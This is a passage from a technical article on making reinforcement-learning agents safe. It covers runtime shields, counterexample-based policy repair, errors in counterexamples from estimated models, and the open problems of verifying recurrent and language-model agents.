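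Another option is to use a shield, a program that leaves the network unchanged but blocks its dangerous actions while it runs. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), the shield computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes a given action and then always takes the safest one available. With a threshold of 0.18, it would block "fast" (0.35) and allow "careful" (0.08). The method provides decision trees that classify states and actions by risk. The user can also request a tree of possible runs in which the blocked action leads to a violation with probability above the threshold. This tree is a path-set counterexample for a single decision.

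A shield of this kind doesn't bound the total risk. Suppose the agent can stop or take a gamble that fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. The risk of each gamble is below the threshold, because the agent could stop afterwards, but the probability that at least one of two gambles fails is 0.19. The engineer therefore has to check the Markov chain induced by the policy and the shield together.

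The methods use different evidence and change different things:

| Method | Evidence | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model repair | failure probabilities of the chain | transition probabilities |
| Ji and Filieri | critical subsystems | learned action values |
| Zhou and Li | path sets | inferred reward |
| Kresse and colleagues | reachable regions, no probabilities | actions in individual cells |
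| Gross | failure probability and a single run | network weights |
| Rieder and colleagues | path sets, to explain a blocked action | actions allowed at runtime |

### False counterexamples from estimated models

A counterexample is only as reliable as the model's probabilities. Suppose the vehicle's true crash probability is 0.15, within the bound of 0.18, and the engineer estimates it from 100 recorded trips. There is about a one in six chance that 19 or more trips end in a crash, in which case the estimated model violates the bound even though the real vehicle doesn't. The opposite error is also common, since with a true probability of 0.20, an estimate from 100 trips falls within the bound more than a third of the time.

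A critical subsystem makes it easier to guard against false alarms, because only its own transitions matter. Lowering any of their probabilities, with the difference going to a safe state, can't raise the failure probability. The engineer can therefore replace each estimate by the lower end of its confidence interval and check whether the subsystem still breaks the bound. For the ice subsystem, suppose the lower limits are 0.49 for reaching the ice, 0.49 for staying there and 0.19 for crashing. The result is

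0.49 × 0.19 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.183,

which still exceeds 0.18. If each limit holds with 95 percent confidence, all three hold together with at least 85 percent. But such precision is expensive. Estimating a probability near 0.5 to within 0.01 takes nearly 10,000 observations at that confidence level.

Simplifying the states introduces further errors. Ji and Filieri's boxes must contain every known unsafe state, but up to 5 or 15 percent of their contents, depending on the environment, may be safe states. The resulting subsystem can include a transition to an unsafe state that never actually occurs. The method discards the simulation if the recorded episodes contain no matching transition. A narrow safe passage between two hazards may still look unsafe, which makes the agent try it less often.

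### Larger policies and language-model agents

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish tools that check single decisions from tools that check whole runs. A tool for single decisions might prove that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Such tools are the most mature, but a policy can pass these checks at every step and still fail over a long run.

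Finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action takes a lot of computation, even for single decisions. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 90.5 percent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent. The survey found no standard benchmarks for whole runs. According to the survey, the main obstacle there is scalability, because the number of states grows rapidly with run length.

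Policies with memory are even harder to debug. A recurrent network, for instance, carries an internal state from one step to the next. Marzari and colleagues point out that verification tools usually overestimate the set of possible internal states. A counterexample may therefore start from an internal state that no real history could produce.

They list transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as an open problem. Common verification methods assume that a network is built from linear pieces, but transformers aren't, and they also process histories of varying length.

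Building an induced chain requires only the network's action in each state, not an analysis of the network itself. The same procedure therefore works for a language model that picks an action from a description of the current state, and Gross cites earlier work that verified language models used as policies in this way. However, the same prompt can produce different answers, and Gross notes that this may happen with a cloud service even when it is set to always choose the most likely next word. A chain built from one answer per state may then differ from the agent's actual behaviour.

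An agent that acts on its entire conversation causes a bigger problem because the conversation has to be part of the state. The chain therefore never returns to an earlier state, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the environment can respond in ten ways each time, there are ten billion possible conversations after ten steps.
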